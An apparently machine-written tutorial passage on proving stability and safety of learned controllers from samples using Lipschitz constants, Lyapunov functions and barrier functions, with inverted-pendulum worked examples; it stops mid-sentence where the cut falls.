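# Lipschitz-based guarantees for learned controllers without an exact model of the dynamics

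## What has to be proved, and what can replace a model

A Lipschitz-based guarantee is a proof that a controller keeps a physical system stable or safe. It is used when nobody has exact equations for the system, and it relies instead on observations and a bound on how sharply the system's response can change between nearby states. A controller is a rule that turns measurements into actions, such as the torque a motor should apply. A learned controller is fitted to data or to a reward signal, and is usually a neural network.

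Lyapunov's method has given control engineers a general way to prove stability for more than a century, but most versions of it start from the equations of motion. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) reports that engineers tend to have a mixture of differential equations, simulation code and observed data instead. Learning does not supply the missing proof. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the guarantees that come with each family of learning methods, and its entry for model-free reinforcement learning, which improves a controller by trial and error against a reward, is "none intrinsic".

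### Stability, safety and their certificates

The inverted pendulum is a standard test case: a rod on a hinge, with a motor at the hinge that has to hold the rod upright. Its state x consists of the angle from the vertical and the angular velocity, and the action u is the motor's torque. At each time step the controller measures x and applies u = π(x), and the system moves to its next state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)))

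Here f is the dynamics and π is the controller, called the policy in reinforcement learning. Together they form the closed loop. Some papers use continuous time, where f gives the rate of change of x rather than the next state, and the arguments carry over with small changes.

Stability is a property of a target state, which for the pendulum is upright and at rest. The target is stable if trajectories that start close to it stay close, and asymptotically stable if they also converge to it. A motor of limited strength can bring the pendulum back to the target only from some starting states, because beyond a certain lean the torque from gravity exceeds what the motor can supply. The region of attraction is the set of states from which the closed loop returns to the target. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) trained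 a neural-network policy on a simulated pendulum of this kind and treated leaving the region of attraction as the failure to avoid.

Elsewhere, safety usually means that no trajectory from the permitted starting states ever enters a set of unsafe states chosen by the designer, such as all leans beyond 30 degrees. Being within the limit now does not guarantee this, because a rod at 25 degrees may be falling too fast for any available torque to stop it before 30. The proof therefore needs a forward invariant set, meaning a set that trajectories never leave once they are inside, that contains all the starting states and none of the unsafe ones.

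Both properties concern the whole future of a trajectory, which nobody can check directly. A certificate is a function that reduces the question to a single step. For stability the certificate is a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and satisfies the decrease condition

V(f(x, π(x))) − V(x) < 0

If this inequality holds at every state other than the target with V(x) ≤ c, and the dynamics are suitably continuous, then those states lie inside the region of attraction. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, suggest thinking of V as a generalised energy, since a system that keeps losing energy eventually comes to rest. This is close to literal for a pendulum hanging down with friction, but an inverted pendulum needs a different function because its potential energy peaks at the upright position. In reinforcement learning,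 one candidate for V(x) is the total undiscounted cost that the policy will incur from x onwards. One step incurs r(x, π(x)) and leaves a remaining cost of V(f(x, π(x))), so V falls by exactly r at each step, and it is enough for r to be positive away from the target. Berkenkamp and colleagues took their Lyapunov candidates from value functions in this way.

A barrier function does the same for safety. It is a function b with b(x) ≥ 0 on the starting states and b(x) < 0 on the unsafe ones. A common condition is b(f(x, π(x))) ≥ (1 − γ)·b(x) for some γ between 0 and 1, which means that b loses at most a fraction γ of its value in each step and so never turns negative. Dawson and colleagues use the opposite sign, which makes the similarity to Lyapunov functions easier to see. Any level set of a Lyapunov function also yields a barrier function. For nonlinear systems, finding a Lyapunov or barrier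 function proves stability or safety, but failing to find one generally doesn't prove the opposite. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) makes this point for barrier functions.

### Why observations alone prove nothing

The decrease condition is hard to prove without a model because it must hold at every state. A solver can search the whole region for a violation if the equations are known, but an engineer who has only observations can test the condition just at the finitely many observed states. Hsieh and colleagues use the term observation compatibility for a candidate V that passes at every sample, which is a much weaker property than being a Lyapunov function.

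A small example shows that finitely many observations cannot establish stability on their own. Let x be the pendulum's lean, F the closed loop, and V(x) = |x|. Suppose the loop was observed to move from 0.4 to 0.22 and from 0.6 to 0.33, so V fell both times. One system that fits is F(x) = 0.55x, which removes 45% of any lean at each step and is stable. Another system agrees with it at 0.4 and 0.6 but has a spike in between, so that F(0.5) = 0.5 and a pendulum released at 0.5 stays there forever. Both systems produce the same two observations, so no method that uses only those observations can tell them apart. More samples do not solve the problem, because a narrower spike can fit between any two neighbouring samples. Assuming only that F is continuous does not help either, because the spike can be smooth.

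Berkenkamp and colleagues write that safe learning of this kind is "impossible without further assumptions". They give the example of a discontinuous system, in which a slight change of policy can produce drastically different behaviour.

However, a spike must be steep. To climb from 0.22 at x = 0.4 to 0.5 at x = 0.5, F has to change 2.8 times as fast as its input. Proving that F never changes that fast therefore rules out the spike.

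### The Lipschitz constant of the closed loop

A function g has the Lipschitz constant L on a region if, for every pair of points x and y in it,

‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ L·‖x − y‖

For a differentiable function of one variable on an interval, L is a bound on the size of the slope. Mathematicians often reserve the name "Lipschitz constant" for the smallest such bound, but Hsieh and colleagues state that for verification L need not be the smallest. They also allow separate, smaller bounds on parts of the region. The value of L depends on the norm and on the relative scaling of angle and velocity. Some systems have no finite L, such as an idealised model of a walking robot in which the velocity jumps when a foot strikes the ground.

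The proof needs a constant for the closed loop as a whole, the map from x to f(x, π(x)). One can assemble it from parts. Let L_x bound how much the next state changes when the state changes and the action stays fixed, let L_u bound how much it changes when the action changes and the state stays fixed, and let L_π be the constant of the policy. For two states x and y, insert the intermediate point f(y, π(x)) and apply the triangle inequality:

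‖f(x, π(x)) − f(y, π(y))‖
≤ ‖f(x, π(x)) − f(y, π(x))‖ + ‖f(y, π(x)) − f(y, π(y))‖
≤ L_x·‖x − y‖ + L_u·‖π(x) − π(y)‖
≤ (L_x + L_u·L_π)·‖x − y‖

Therefore L_cl ≤ L_x + L_u·L_π. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) derive this bound for systems with random noise in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, holding the noise fixed while comparing the two states.

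Take L_x = 1.05, L_u = 0.1 and L_π = 5. Under the same torque, the distance between two pendulum states grows by at most 5% in a step. A unit difference in torque shifts the next state by at most 0.1, and the policy's torque changes by at most 5 per unit of state. The bound for the closed loop is therefore 1.05 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.55. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a coarser formula, L_f·(L_π + 1), in which one constant L_f covers state and action jointly. With distances in the 1-norm, the sum of the absolute differences, the smallest L_f that these values guarantee is 1.05, and the formula gives 6.3. This bound is about four times as large for the same system, so a proof that uses it needs more closely spaced samples.

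The pendulum can stay upright even when the bound is above 1. In the system x(t+1) = 1.05x(t) + 0.1u(t), a lean grows by 5% a step if the motor does nothing. The policy u = −5x gives F(x) = 0.55x, the stable system of the example. If the motor is connected the wrong way round, so that u = 5x, then F(x) = 1.55x and the rod tips over. Both loops have the same L_x, L_u and L_π, and therefore the same bound. The constants don't depend on the direction in which the controller pushes, so on their own they cannot prove stability any more than the samples can.

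The bound L_cl = 1.55 and the two observations together complete the proof. The observation at 0.4 implies F(0.5) ≤ 0.22 + 1.55 × 0.1 = 0.375, and the observation at 0.6 implies F(0.5) ≥ 0.33 − 0.155 = 0.175, so the spike up to 0.5 is impossible. Similarly, for any x between 0.4 and 0.6, F(x) is at least 0.02 and at most 0.22 + 1.55·(x − 0.4), which is less than x. So V falls at every state between the two samples. If the best available bound had been 3, the spike would still have been possible, and the engineer would have had to sample more closely. To cover a whole region, the engineer repeats this argument over enough samples.

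### What the engineer may know instead of the equations

The amount of data that a proof needs, and the kind, depend on what the engineer already knows about f.

Lipschitz constants are useful even in the most favourable case, when the full equations are known. Badings and colleagues assume known dynamics and use a neural network as their certificate. Because the state space is continuous, they cannot check every state individually, so they check that the certificate decreases at a finite set of points and use a Lipschitz constant to extend the result to the remaining states.

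Engineers often have a rough model, such as the textbook pendulum with guessed mass and friction. Berkenkamp and colleagues write the true dynamics as f = h + g, where h is the known model and g the unknown error. They assume a statistical model, fitted to measurements, whose predictions stay within a stated distance of f at all states and actions at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Schoellig and colleagues describe the general approach, which treats such errors as an outside disturbance of limited size. The conclusion is then generally weaker, since the state may settle only in a neighbourhood of the target whose size depends on that limit.

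With black-box access, the engineer has no model but can put the system into a chosen state, apply a chosen action and record what follows. Code can do this repeatedly in a simulator, but on a real pendulum somebody has to bring the rod to a given angle and speed for every sample. Samari and colleagues therefore consider Lipschitz methods suited primarily to simulators, especially because the number of samples on a grid grows exponentially with the dimension. Ten values per coordinate make 100 states for the pendulum, which has two state variables, and a million for a system with six. A proof from simulator queries holds for the simulator, and it covers the physical machine only if the engineer can bound the difference between the two.

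The hardest case is a fixed data set, perhaps the log of one run, which the engineer cannot extend. Far from any recorded state, the Lipschitz bound becomes too loose to be conclusive. Knowing the structure of the dynamics can make up for the missing data. If the dynamics are linear, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), with n state variables and m inputs, and the recording is free of noise, then Samari and colleagues need only that the matrix of recorded states and inputs have rank n + m. For a pendulum close to upright, where a linear description is a fair approximation, n + m = 3, so as few as three well-chosen steps could suffice. Lipschitz methods need more samples because they work without knowing whether the system is linear, polynomial or neither.

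### What "without an exact model" still assumes

Without the equations, the proof relies mostly on the Lipschitz constant, which must be a true upper bound over the region in question. An overestimate increases the number of samples needed, but an underestimate invalidates the proof, and the error may not show up in the calculation. For L_π, the engineer can inspect the network, although computing its smallest constant exactly is intractable, so methods compute upper bounds instead. L_x and L_u belong to the unknown system and have to come from physical knowledge or estimates.

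The region must be bounded. A locally Lipschitz function has a finite Lipschitz constant on a closed and bounded region, but it may have none over all states, and finitely many samples could not cover all states either. The guarantee then does not apply to states outside the region, which is one reason the proofs use level sets that trajectories do not leave. Hsieh and colleagues also exclude a small ball around the target from the region they check, for numerical reasons.

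Most of these methods also assume that the controller and the verifier can access the full state. A camera that records the pendulum's angle but not its velocity supplies only an output, and Schoellig and colleagues single out learning from outputs alone as particularly challenging. Finally, the two-sample argument above treated the readings 0.22 and 0.33 as free of noise. If each reading could be off by 0.1, every upper bound would rise by 0.1. The proof would still hold at x = 0.5, where the bound would be 0.475, but it would fail close to x = 0.6 if it used the left-hand sample alone, because the bound there would be about 0.63. Without a limit on the error, there would be no upper bound to compute, so deterministic proofs usually assume a known bound on the noise.

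### Direct and indirect methods

Methods for proving a guarantee from data are either indirect or direct. An indirect method fits a model of the dynamics and then applies model-based tools to it. For example, *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) identifies the dynamics from data collected beforehand, then uses the identified model to construct and verify a neural controller and a neural Lyapunov function. A direct method works from the recorded data without fitting a model, as the two-sample argument did.

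Samari and colleagues favour the direct route. Their main objection to the indirect one is that the mismatch between a fitted model and the true system is hard to quantify, above all for nonlinear systems, and a proof about the model guarantees little about the true system until that mismatch is bounded. The direct route doesn't need this bound, but it still has to account for states that the data missed. A Lipschitz constant can address either problem. An earlier indirect method by Zhou and colleagues, as Hsieh and colleagues describe it, built an approximation of f from evenly spaced samples, bounded its error with the Lipschitz constant, and verified the approximation with the error added. Hsieh and colleagues also use the constant, but they don't approximate f. They use the samples to bound the rate of change of V along trajectories directly, since the decrease condition requires only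 that quantity.

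## Proving stability from a grid of samples

The two-sample argument proved that V falls at every state between 0.4 and 0.6. A stability proof needs the same result for a whole region, usually in several dimensions. The simplest method is to sample the closed loop on a regular grid and require V to fall by enough at each grid point to guarantee that it also falls at the states between that point and its neighbours.

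### The sampling rule

Let g be a function with Lipschitz constant L_g on a region, and suppose an engineer wants to prove that g(x) < 0 throughout it. The engineer picks samples x_1, …, x_N such that every state in the region lies within a distance τ of at least one sample. This τ is the covering radius. The rule is that if

g(x_i) < −L_g·τ

at every sample, then g is negative at every state. For the proof, take any state x and let x_i be its nearest sample. Moving from x_i to x can raise g by at most L_g times the distance, so

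g(x) ≤ g(x_i) + L_g·‖x − x_i‖ < −L_g·τ + L_g·τ = 0

For stability, write F(x) = f(x, π(x)) for the closed loop and let g(x) = V(F(x)) − V(x), the change in V over one step. The decrease condition is then g(x) < 0. If L_V is a Lipschitz constant of V, then for any two states x and y

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ |V(F(x)) − V(F(y))| + |V(x) − V(y)|
≤ L_V·L_cl·‖x − y‖ + L_V·‖x − y‖

so L_g ≤ L_V·(L_cl + 1). Berkenkamp and colleagues use the same expression, with their coarser bound in place of L_cl.

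The engineer puts the system into each grid state, lets the policy act for one step, records the next state and evaluates V at both states. The check doesn't require the equations of motion, because the formula for V is known. If every sample passes, the guarantee covers the largest level set of V that fits inside the region, because trajectories that start in a level set stay among the checked states. Samples just outside the level set must also pass if they are the nearest samples to states inside it.

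The rule applies to any condition of the form g < 0. In *Learning Certified Control Using Contraction Metric* (Sun, Jha and Fan, 2020), g is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, and g < 0 guarantees that a robot with known dynamics converges to whatever reference trajectory it has to follow. This g depends on the current state, the reference state and the reference action, so a grid for the pendulum would have five dimensions instead of two.

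### What the grid costs

The pendulum example has L_cl = 1.55. With L_V = 1, this gives L_g = 2.55. If V falls by at least 0.05 at every sample, the rule requires 2.55·τ < 0.05, so τ must be below about 0.0196.

Let the region be the cube in which every coordinate lies between −1 and 1. The engineer divides each axis into k equal parts and places one sample at the centre of each of the k^n cells, where n is the number of state variables. The points in a cell farthest from its sample are the corners, at a distance of √n/k, so k must exceed 51·√n.

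| State variables | Samples per axis | Total samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 52 |
| 2 | 73 | about 5,300 |
| 3 | 89 | about 705,000 |
| 4 | 103 | about 1.1 × 10^8 |
| 6 | 125 | about 3.8 × 10^12 |

At a thousand samples a second, the two-dimensional grid takes about five seconds and the six-dimensional one about 120 years.

The grid needs roughly (√n·L_g/m)^n samples in total, where m is the margin, here 0.05. Because the dimension n is in the exponent, a smaller margin or a larger L_g increases the number of samples by a greater factor as n grows. Halving m or doubling L_g multiplies the number by 4 in two dimensions and by 64 in six. If the engineer had only the coarser value of 6.3 for L_cl, L_g would rise from 2.55 to 7.3, and the grid would need about 8 times as many samples in two dimensions and about 550 times as many in six.

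Leaving out the corners of the cube helps only a little. If the level sets of V are round, the largest one that fits inside the cube fills 79% of it in two dimensions and 8% in six. In six dimensions, that still leaves about 3 × 10^11 samples. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest a grid that adapts its spacing to the system.

The rule also discards information. In the two-sample argument the observed states were 0.4 and 0.6, so τ = 0.1 and the rule demands a fall of more than 0.255 at each. The falls were 0.18 and 0.27. The sample at 0.4 therefore fails, even though the argument proved that V falls everywhere in between. The difference comes from the "+ 1" in L_V·(L_cl + 1), which allows for the largest possible change in V(x) between the sample and x. That allowance is unnecessary, since anyone can compute V(x) from its formula. Only V(F(x)) is unknown, and a sharper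 test is

V(F(x_i)) + L_V·L_cl·‖x − x_i‖ − V(x) < 0

At x = 0.5 the left-hand side is 0.22 + 0.155 − 0.5 = −0.125, whereas the grid rule only bounds the change in V by −0.18 + 0.255 = 0.075, which is positive and so does not show that V decreases. However, the sharper test must hold at every x around the sample, so the engineer needs an optimiser or a solver to check it, while the grid rule needs one comparison per sample.

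### Why the rule fails at the target state

A margin of 0.05 at every sample is impossible if the region contains the target. The closed loop stays at the target, so the change in V there, g(0), is zero. By the Lipschitz property, V can fall by at most L_g·d at a sample a distance d from the target. A sample passes only if V falls by more than L_g·τ, which requires d > τ. But some sample must lie within τ of the target, and that sample fails. This is true for every τ, so a finer grid does not help.

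In practice, samples farther than τ from the target can also fail. For the stable loop F(x) = 0.55x with V(x) = |x|, V falls by 0.45·|x| per step, which exceeds 2.55·τ only if |x| is more than about 5.7·τ. With τ = 0.0196, all samples within 0.11 of the target fail. Most Lyapunov functions behave similarly. The standard condition for exponential stability, as Dawson and colleagues state it, requires V to fall at a rate proportional to a power of the distance from the target, so the required rate shrinks to zero as the distance does.

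The usual remedy is to exclude a small ball of radius ε around the target and check the decrease condition everywhere else. The proof then shows that the state ends up near the target, but not that it converges to it. Suppose the check succeeds for the example loop at all states more than 0.12 from the target. Trajectories from the surrounding level set must then enter the ball, but they may leave it again. The target maps to itself and the loop's Lipschitz constant is 1.55, so a state within 0.12 of the target moves to a state within 1.55 × 0.12 = 0.186 of it. From there V falls until the state is back in the ball. The pendulum therefore ends up within 0.186 of upright (about 11 degrees if x is in radians) and stays there.

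It is often enough to prove stability with respect to a small set around the target instead of the target alone. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues, 2022) defines stability this way. It proves that if the target is asymptotically stable, some neural network satisfies the Lyapunov conditions everywhere in a region except an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of the target. The paper excludes this neighbourhood because training only approximates a Lyapunov function, and close to the target the function's values are smaller than the approximation error.

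To prove convergence to the target itself, the engineer needs local information. Zhou and colleagues assume that the linearised system is known, that is, the matrices A and B for which Ax + Bu describes the dynamics close to the target. This is much less than a full model. For the pendulum, linearising replaces sin θ with θ in the gravity term, and at a lean of 0.12 radians the two differ by less than 0.0003. Standard methods for linear systems then supply a quadratic Lyapunov function that is valid close to the target. Zhou and colleagues combine this function with the learned V, which proves that every trajectory enters a level set containing the excluded ball. If that level set lies inside the region where the quadratic function proves convergence, the trajectory goes on to the target. They assume that it does, because the ball is small. An engineer who applies the theorem would have to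 check this assumption, which requires a bound on how fast the true system departs from its linearisation.

A smaller excluded ball gives a stronger result, but on a uniform grid, halving ε requires halving τ everywhere, which takes 2^n times as many samples. Most of these would be unnecessary, because in the example a sample at distance d from the target only needs neighbours within about 0.18·d. If the spacing instead grows in proportion to d, each halving of ε adds the same number of samples rather than multiplying the total.

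### Fitting the Lyapunov function to the closed loop

So far V has been fixed in advance, and a poor choice can limit how much of the region of attraction we can verify, even for a good controller. The level sets of a quadratic V are ellipses, and if the true region is long and bent, the largest ellipse inside it may cover only a small part. *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2018) trains V so that one of its level sets takes the shape of the region of attraction. The method treats the policy as fixed and uses only a Lipschitz constant for the closed loop and observations of what follows from chosen states.

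Richards and colleagues use the candidate v(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x), the squared length of the output of a neural network φ. Training an ordinary network could leave it nonzero at the target or not positive elsewhere, so they design the architecture to prevent both. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and applies an activation function such as tanh, which is zero only at zero. The top block of W has the form GᵀG + εI, where I is the identity matrix and ε is here a small positive constant. This block maps only the zero vector to zero, whatever G is. The whole network therefore outputs zero only at the target, so v is zero there and positive elsewhere for any weights. This design requires each layer to be at least as wide as the one before it. The older sum-of-squares method also writes v as a quadratic form, but in monomials that the engineer chooses beforehand, and it requires polynomial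 dynamics.

That leaves the decrease condition and the shape. Richards and colleagues treat the shape as a classification problem, in which states inside the region of attraction should have v below a fixed level and all others should have v above it. Nobody knows the correct labels at the start, so the algorithm works outwards from a small region that it can already prove:

1. It finds the largest level c for which the grid rule holds throughout the set v ≤ c.
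2. It draws random states from a slightly larger set, v ≤ αc with α > 1, and runs the closed loop for T steps from each.
3. It labels a state safe if the state is in the proven set at the start or at the end of the run, since trajectories in that set converge to the target. It labels the remaining states unsafe, although some of them may simply need more than T steps.
4. It adjusts the network's weights to separate the two groups, with a penalty wherever v fails to fall at a safe state.
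5. It repeats the grid check for the new v, because the penalty discourages violations without excluding them.

If the constants are correct, the fifth step keeps the result sound, and a badly trained v leads only to a smaller certified region. The engineer can reuse the recorded next states in each round, since changing v does not change the closed loop. However, a new v has a new Lipschitz constant, and a steeper v may require a finer grid. The certified region may not grow in every round, and it may never fill the true region of attraction.

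The problem at the target also arises during training. Richards and colleagues report that v flattens out there and that the decrease condition tends to fail, so they use a large penalty and divide it by v(x) to give more weight to states close to the target. These measures improve the network, but they cannot make the sample nearest to the target pass the grid rule, so a strict proof still has to treat a neighbourhood of the target separately. The second step also runs the system from states that may lie outside the region of attraction, which is harmless in a simulator, but a physical pendulum started from such a state would fall over.

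### Letting counterexamples choose the samples

The method of Hsieh and colleagues aims to use fewer samples than a full grid. It also treats the controller as fixed and searches for V, but it starts with a few samples and adds more only where the proof fails. Computer scientists call this pattern counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. One program, the learner, proposes a candidate V that fits all samples so far. Another, the verifier, tries to prove that the candidate satisfies the Lyapunov conditions. If the proof fails, the verifier returns a state to sample next.

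Hsieh and colleagues work in continuous time, where f(x) is the rate of change of the state under the controller. V then changes along a trajectory at the rate ∇V(x)·f(x), where the gradient ∇V(x) is the vector of partial derivatives of V, and the decrease condition is that this rate be negative. Let x̄ be a sampled state and ȳ = f(x̄) the rate of change observed there. For any other state x in the same region,

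∇V(x)·f(x) = ∇V(x)·ȳ + ∇V(x)·(f(x) − f(x̄))
≤ ∇V(x)·ȳ + ‖∇V(x)‖·L_R·‖x − x̄‖

Here L_R is a Lipschitz constant that needs to hold only in that region. This is the continuous-time counterpart of the sharper test. The formula for V gives ∇V(x) exactly, so only f has to be estimated from the sample. If the right-hand side is negative, V decreases at x.

The regional constant matters because a controller is steeper at some states than at others. For instance, when a motor has reached its torque limit, it applies the same torque at all nearby states, so L_π is zero there and the closed loop changes no faster than the pendulum under constant torque. A single constant would have to cover the steepest part of the policy.

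Each sample gives an upper bound at x, and one negative bound is enough, even if it does not come from the nearest sample. Suppose ‖∇V(x)‖ = 1 and L_R = 2. A sample at distance 0.1 with ∇V(x)·ȳ = −0.1 gives a bound of −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1, which is inconclusive. Another sample at distance 0.2 with ∇V(x)·ȳ = −0.6 gives −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2, which is sufficient. The verifier therefore tries several samples for each state.

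### Why it helps to bound the derivative directly

The alternative is to bound the dynamics first, as Zhou and colleagues do with a neural network fitted to their samples. Call the fitted network f̂, its Lipschitz constant L̂, and its largest error at any sample α. At a distance d from the nearest sample, the error is at most

L·d + α + L̂·d

because f may have changed since the sample, the network may have been wrong at the sample, and the network's own output may have changed as well. To be sure that V falls, the engineer multiplies this sum by the size of the gradient and adds it to ∇V(x)·f̂(x). The direct bound needs only the first term. With L = 2, L̂ = 3, α = 0.01 and d = 0.01, the allowances are 0.06 and 0.02 per unit of gradient.

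For the same sample and the same constants, the bound through f̂ is never lower than the direct one. The constants guarantee only that f̂(x) lies within α + L̂·d of the old reading ȳ, so ∇V(x)·f̂(x) can be lower than ∇V(x)·ȳ by at most ‖∇V(x)‖·(α + L̂·d), and the extra allowance adds back exactly this amount. The estimate f̂(x) may well be closer to f(x) than ȳ is, but the proof cannot use this because the constants don't guarantee it. Zhou and colleagues loosen the bound a little more by using the largest gradient anywhere in the region instead of the gradient at x.

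### Checking and refining region by region

The verifier divides the state space into simplices whose corners are the sampled states. A simplex is a triangle in two dimensions and a tetrahedron in three, and in n dimensions it has n + 1 corners. The verifier uses a Delaunay triangulation, a standard way of joining points into simplices that overlap only at their boundaries.

For each region, the verifier uses a solver for nonlinear inequalities to check whether the region contains a state x at which all n + 1 upper bounds are zero or more. If there is no such state, at least one bound is negative at every state in the region, and the region is proved. When V is a polynomial, this problem is decidable but NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

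If the solver returns such a state, either V does not decrease there or the samples are too far apart to show that it does. To find out which, the verifier samples the system at that state and computes ∇V(x)·f(x). If the result is zero or positive, the candidate is wrong, and the verifier sends the new sample to the learner as a counterexample. If the result is negative, the verifier keeps the candidate and uses the new sample as a corner of smaller regions, which it checks in turn. If the solver runs out of time, the verifier treats the region as unproved, samples its centre and divides it there.

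The region around each sample can be large where the Lyapunov function V falls quickly or the dynamics change slowly, but it must be small where V barely falls, so more samples are needed there. Close to the target, the regions must shrink in proportion to their distance from it. A uniform grid has the same spacing everywhere, so it cannot save samples by using larger regions where the proof is easier.

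Hsieh and colleagues prove that a region-by-region proof exists for a given V exactly when a proof from evenly spaced samples exists. They also prove that evenly spaced samples suffice for every true Lyapunov function if they are close enough together. This is because ∇V(x)·f(x) is continuous, and a continuous function that is negative on a closed and bounded region stays below some fixed negative number −β. A grid whose radius is small enough compared with β therefore passes. The theorem requires leaving out the target, where the derivative is zero and no such β exists. It also doesn't give the size of β, so nobody can know in advance how many samples a proof will take. In the worst case, that number still grows exponentially with the dimension.

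### Why the search stops

This search could run forever, because there are infinitely many candidates and the learner might keep proposing slightly different functions that all fail. Hsieh and colleagues prevent this by restricting V to functions that are linear in their parameters, such as the quadratic V(x) = ½·xᵀΘx, where the parameters are the entries of the symmetric matrix Θ. There are three parameters for a system with two state variables and 21 for one with six. V need not be quadratic in x, and replacing each coordinate of x by its tanh also works. A neural network with several trainable layers, like that of Richards and colleagues, is not linear in its parameters.

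The learner's problem is simple because V is linear in its parameters. Each sample requires V(x̄) > 0 and ∇V(x̄)·ȳ < 0, which are both linear inequalities in the parameters. These inequalities confine the parameters to a polytope, a region with flat sides. The learner's candidate is the polytope's analytic centre, the point that maximises the sum of the logarithms of the slacks in all the inequalities. This keeps the candidate away from every side. If the polytope is empty, no function of the chosen form is a Lyapunov function for this region, and the engineer has to try a richer form.

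Every counterexample adds an inequality that the rejected candidate violates. Since that candidate was at the centre of the polytope, the cut removes a substantial part of it. A theorem on cutting-plane methods gives a number of cuts after which the remaining set contains no ball of radius γ. If the learner reaches that number without success, the algorithm can report that no Lyapunov function of the chosen form stays valid under all parameter changes of size up to γ. The user also limits the refinement of each candidate by setting a smallest region size. If the verifier fails on a region below that size, the algorithm stops and reports that the candidate is neither proved nor refuted.

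In the experiments by Hsieh and colleagues, reaching the limit on the number of candidates would give almost no evidence about whether a Lyapunov function exists. They set the limit at 40, whereas the formula in the theorem gives about 8,800 cuts for three parameters and γ = 0.1. By the same formula, 40 failures rule out only sets of solutions that contain a ball of radius 0.45, and the largest ball that fits into the initial parameter space has radius 0.5. A positive result does not depend on the limit, because the verifier proves it for each region.

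The method needs freer access to the system than a fixed grid does, because the solver determines each new sample point during the run. Hsieh and colleagues note that normal operation may never reach some of these states. They also doubt that the approach should be extended to designing the controller along with V, because they suspect that a search that stops at the first candidate to pass would produce controllers that are only barely stable.

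## Proving safety from samples with barrier functions

A safety proof can use the same kind of experiments as a stability proof and often needs fewer, because it only has to show that no trajectory crosses a certain level of the barrier function.

### Three conditions, one of which needs experiments

Samari and colleagues define a barrier function B with the opposite sign from the b introduced earlier, so that high values of B mean danger. Let F be the closed loop and T the number of steps that the guarantee should cover. The system is safe for T steps if there are numbers p, q and c ≥ 0 with p + cT < q such that

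B(x) ≤ p at every starting state,
B(x) ≥ q at every unsafe state,
B(F(x)) ≤ B(x) + c at every state in the region.

Along a trajectory, B starts at p or less and increases by at most c per step. After T steps it is at most p + cT, which is below q, so the state cannot be unsafe. If c = 0, the guarantee has no time limit.

The conditions on the starting states and the unsafe states involve only B, whose formula is known, and two sets that the designer has chosen, so a computer can check both conditions without running the system. Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, suggest doing this with bound propagation, which passes whole boxes of states through a neural network and bounds the output. Only the crossing condition, on B(F(x)), contains the unknown dynamics.

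### From infinitely many constraints to finitely many

To find B, Samari and colleagues describe a construction that they adapt from work by Nejati, Zamani and co-authors. The engineer gives B a fixed form with adjustable parameters θ, such as a polynomial with unknown coefficients, and writes each condition as g(x, θ) ≤ 0. For the crossing condition, g(x, θ) = B(F(x)) − B(x) − c. Finding a barrier function then becomes a robust optimisation problem, meaning one whose constraints must hold for every x in a continuous set:

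minimise μ, subject to g(x, θ) ≤ μ for every x in the relevant set.

If the minimum is zero or less, the corresponding B satisfies all three conditions. This problem cannot be solved directly because it has infinitely many constraints and F is unknown, so the engineer keeps only the constraints at N samples. At each sample x_i, one experiment gives F(x_i), and the crossing condition becomes an ordinary inequality in θ. If B is a polynomial, these inequalities are linear in its coefficients, and standard solvers can handle very large numbers of them.

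Let μ* be the minimum of the sampled problem and θ* the parameters that attain it. Let τ be the covering radius of the samples and L_g a Lipschitz constant of g in x. The validity condition is

μ* + L_g·τ ≤ 0

The proof is the same as for the basic grid rule. For any state x, g is at most μ* at the nearest sample and can rise by at most L_g·τ between that sample and x, so g(x, θ*) ≤ 0 at every state.

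The constant L_g depends on B, which is unknown until the problem has been solved. The engineer either computes L_g afterwards or limits the coefficients in advance and uses a constant that covers all permitted choices. Scaling B up doesn't help, because multiplying B, p, q and c by ten multiplies both μ* and L_g by ten. The proof works for any parameters whose worst value over the samples is −L_g·τ or lower, even if θ* is not the true optimum. Samples drawn at random can replace the grid, but the guarantee then holds only with a stated confidence.

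### Why the proof may cover only a limited time

If the system stays in the region, a grid can never prove the crossing condition with c = 0, because the margin L_g·τ would require B to fall by a fixed amount repeatedly.

At the sample x_i where B is lowest, the check requires B(F(x_i)) ≤ B(x_i) + c − L_g·τ. Some sample lies within τ of F(x_i), and B is at most L_B·τ higher there, where L_B is a Lipschitz constant of B. With L_g = L_B·(L_cl + 1), the value of B at that sample is at most B(x_i) + c − L_B·L_cl·τ. B is at least B(x_i) at every sample, so c must be at least L_B·L_cl·τ.

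For the stable pendulum loop F(x) = 0.55x, with B(x) = |x|, the bound L_cl = 1.55 and τ = 0.01, c is at least 0.0155. If the pendulum starts within 0.2 of upright and every lean beyond 0.5 is unsafe, the proof can allow B to rise by at most 0.3 in total. It therefore covers at most 19 steps, although the pendulum in fact stays safe forever. Halving the grid spacing only doubles the number of steps.

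The limit disappears if the engineer compares B(F(x)) with a fixed level rather than with B(x). Let B(x) = |x| − 0.5, so the safe set is B ≤ 0. The condition is then only that B(F(x)) ≤ 0 at every state in this set. Four samples, at ±0.125 and ±0.375, cover the set with τ = 0.125. The largest lean observed after one step is about 0.206, and the Lipschitz bound adds 1.55 × 0.125 ≈ 0.194 between samples. No state in the safe set can therefore move beyond 0.4 in one step, so the four samples prove that a system starting in the set stays there for all time.

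### Using fewer samples away from the boundary

The example is easy because every state moves well inside the safe set. In general, states close to the boundary have little room for error and states deep inside have plenty. Mulagaleti and Del Prete use this to let the samples thin out towards the interior. Their crossing condition is

B(F(x)) ≤ (1 − r)·B(x) for every x with B(x) ≤ 0

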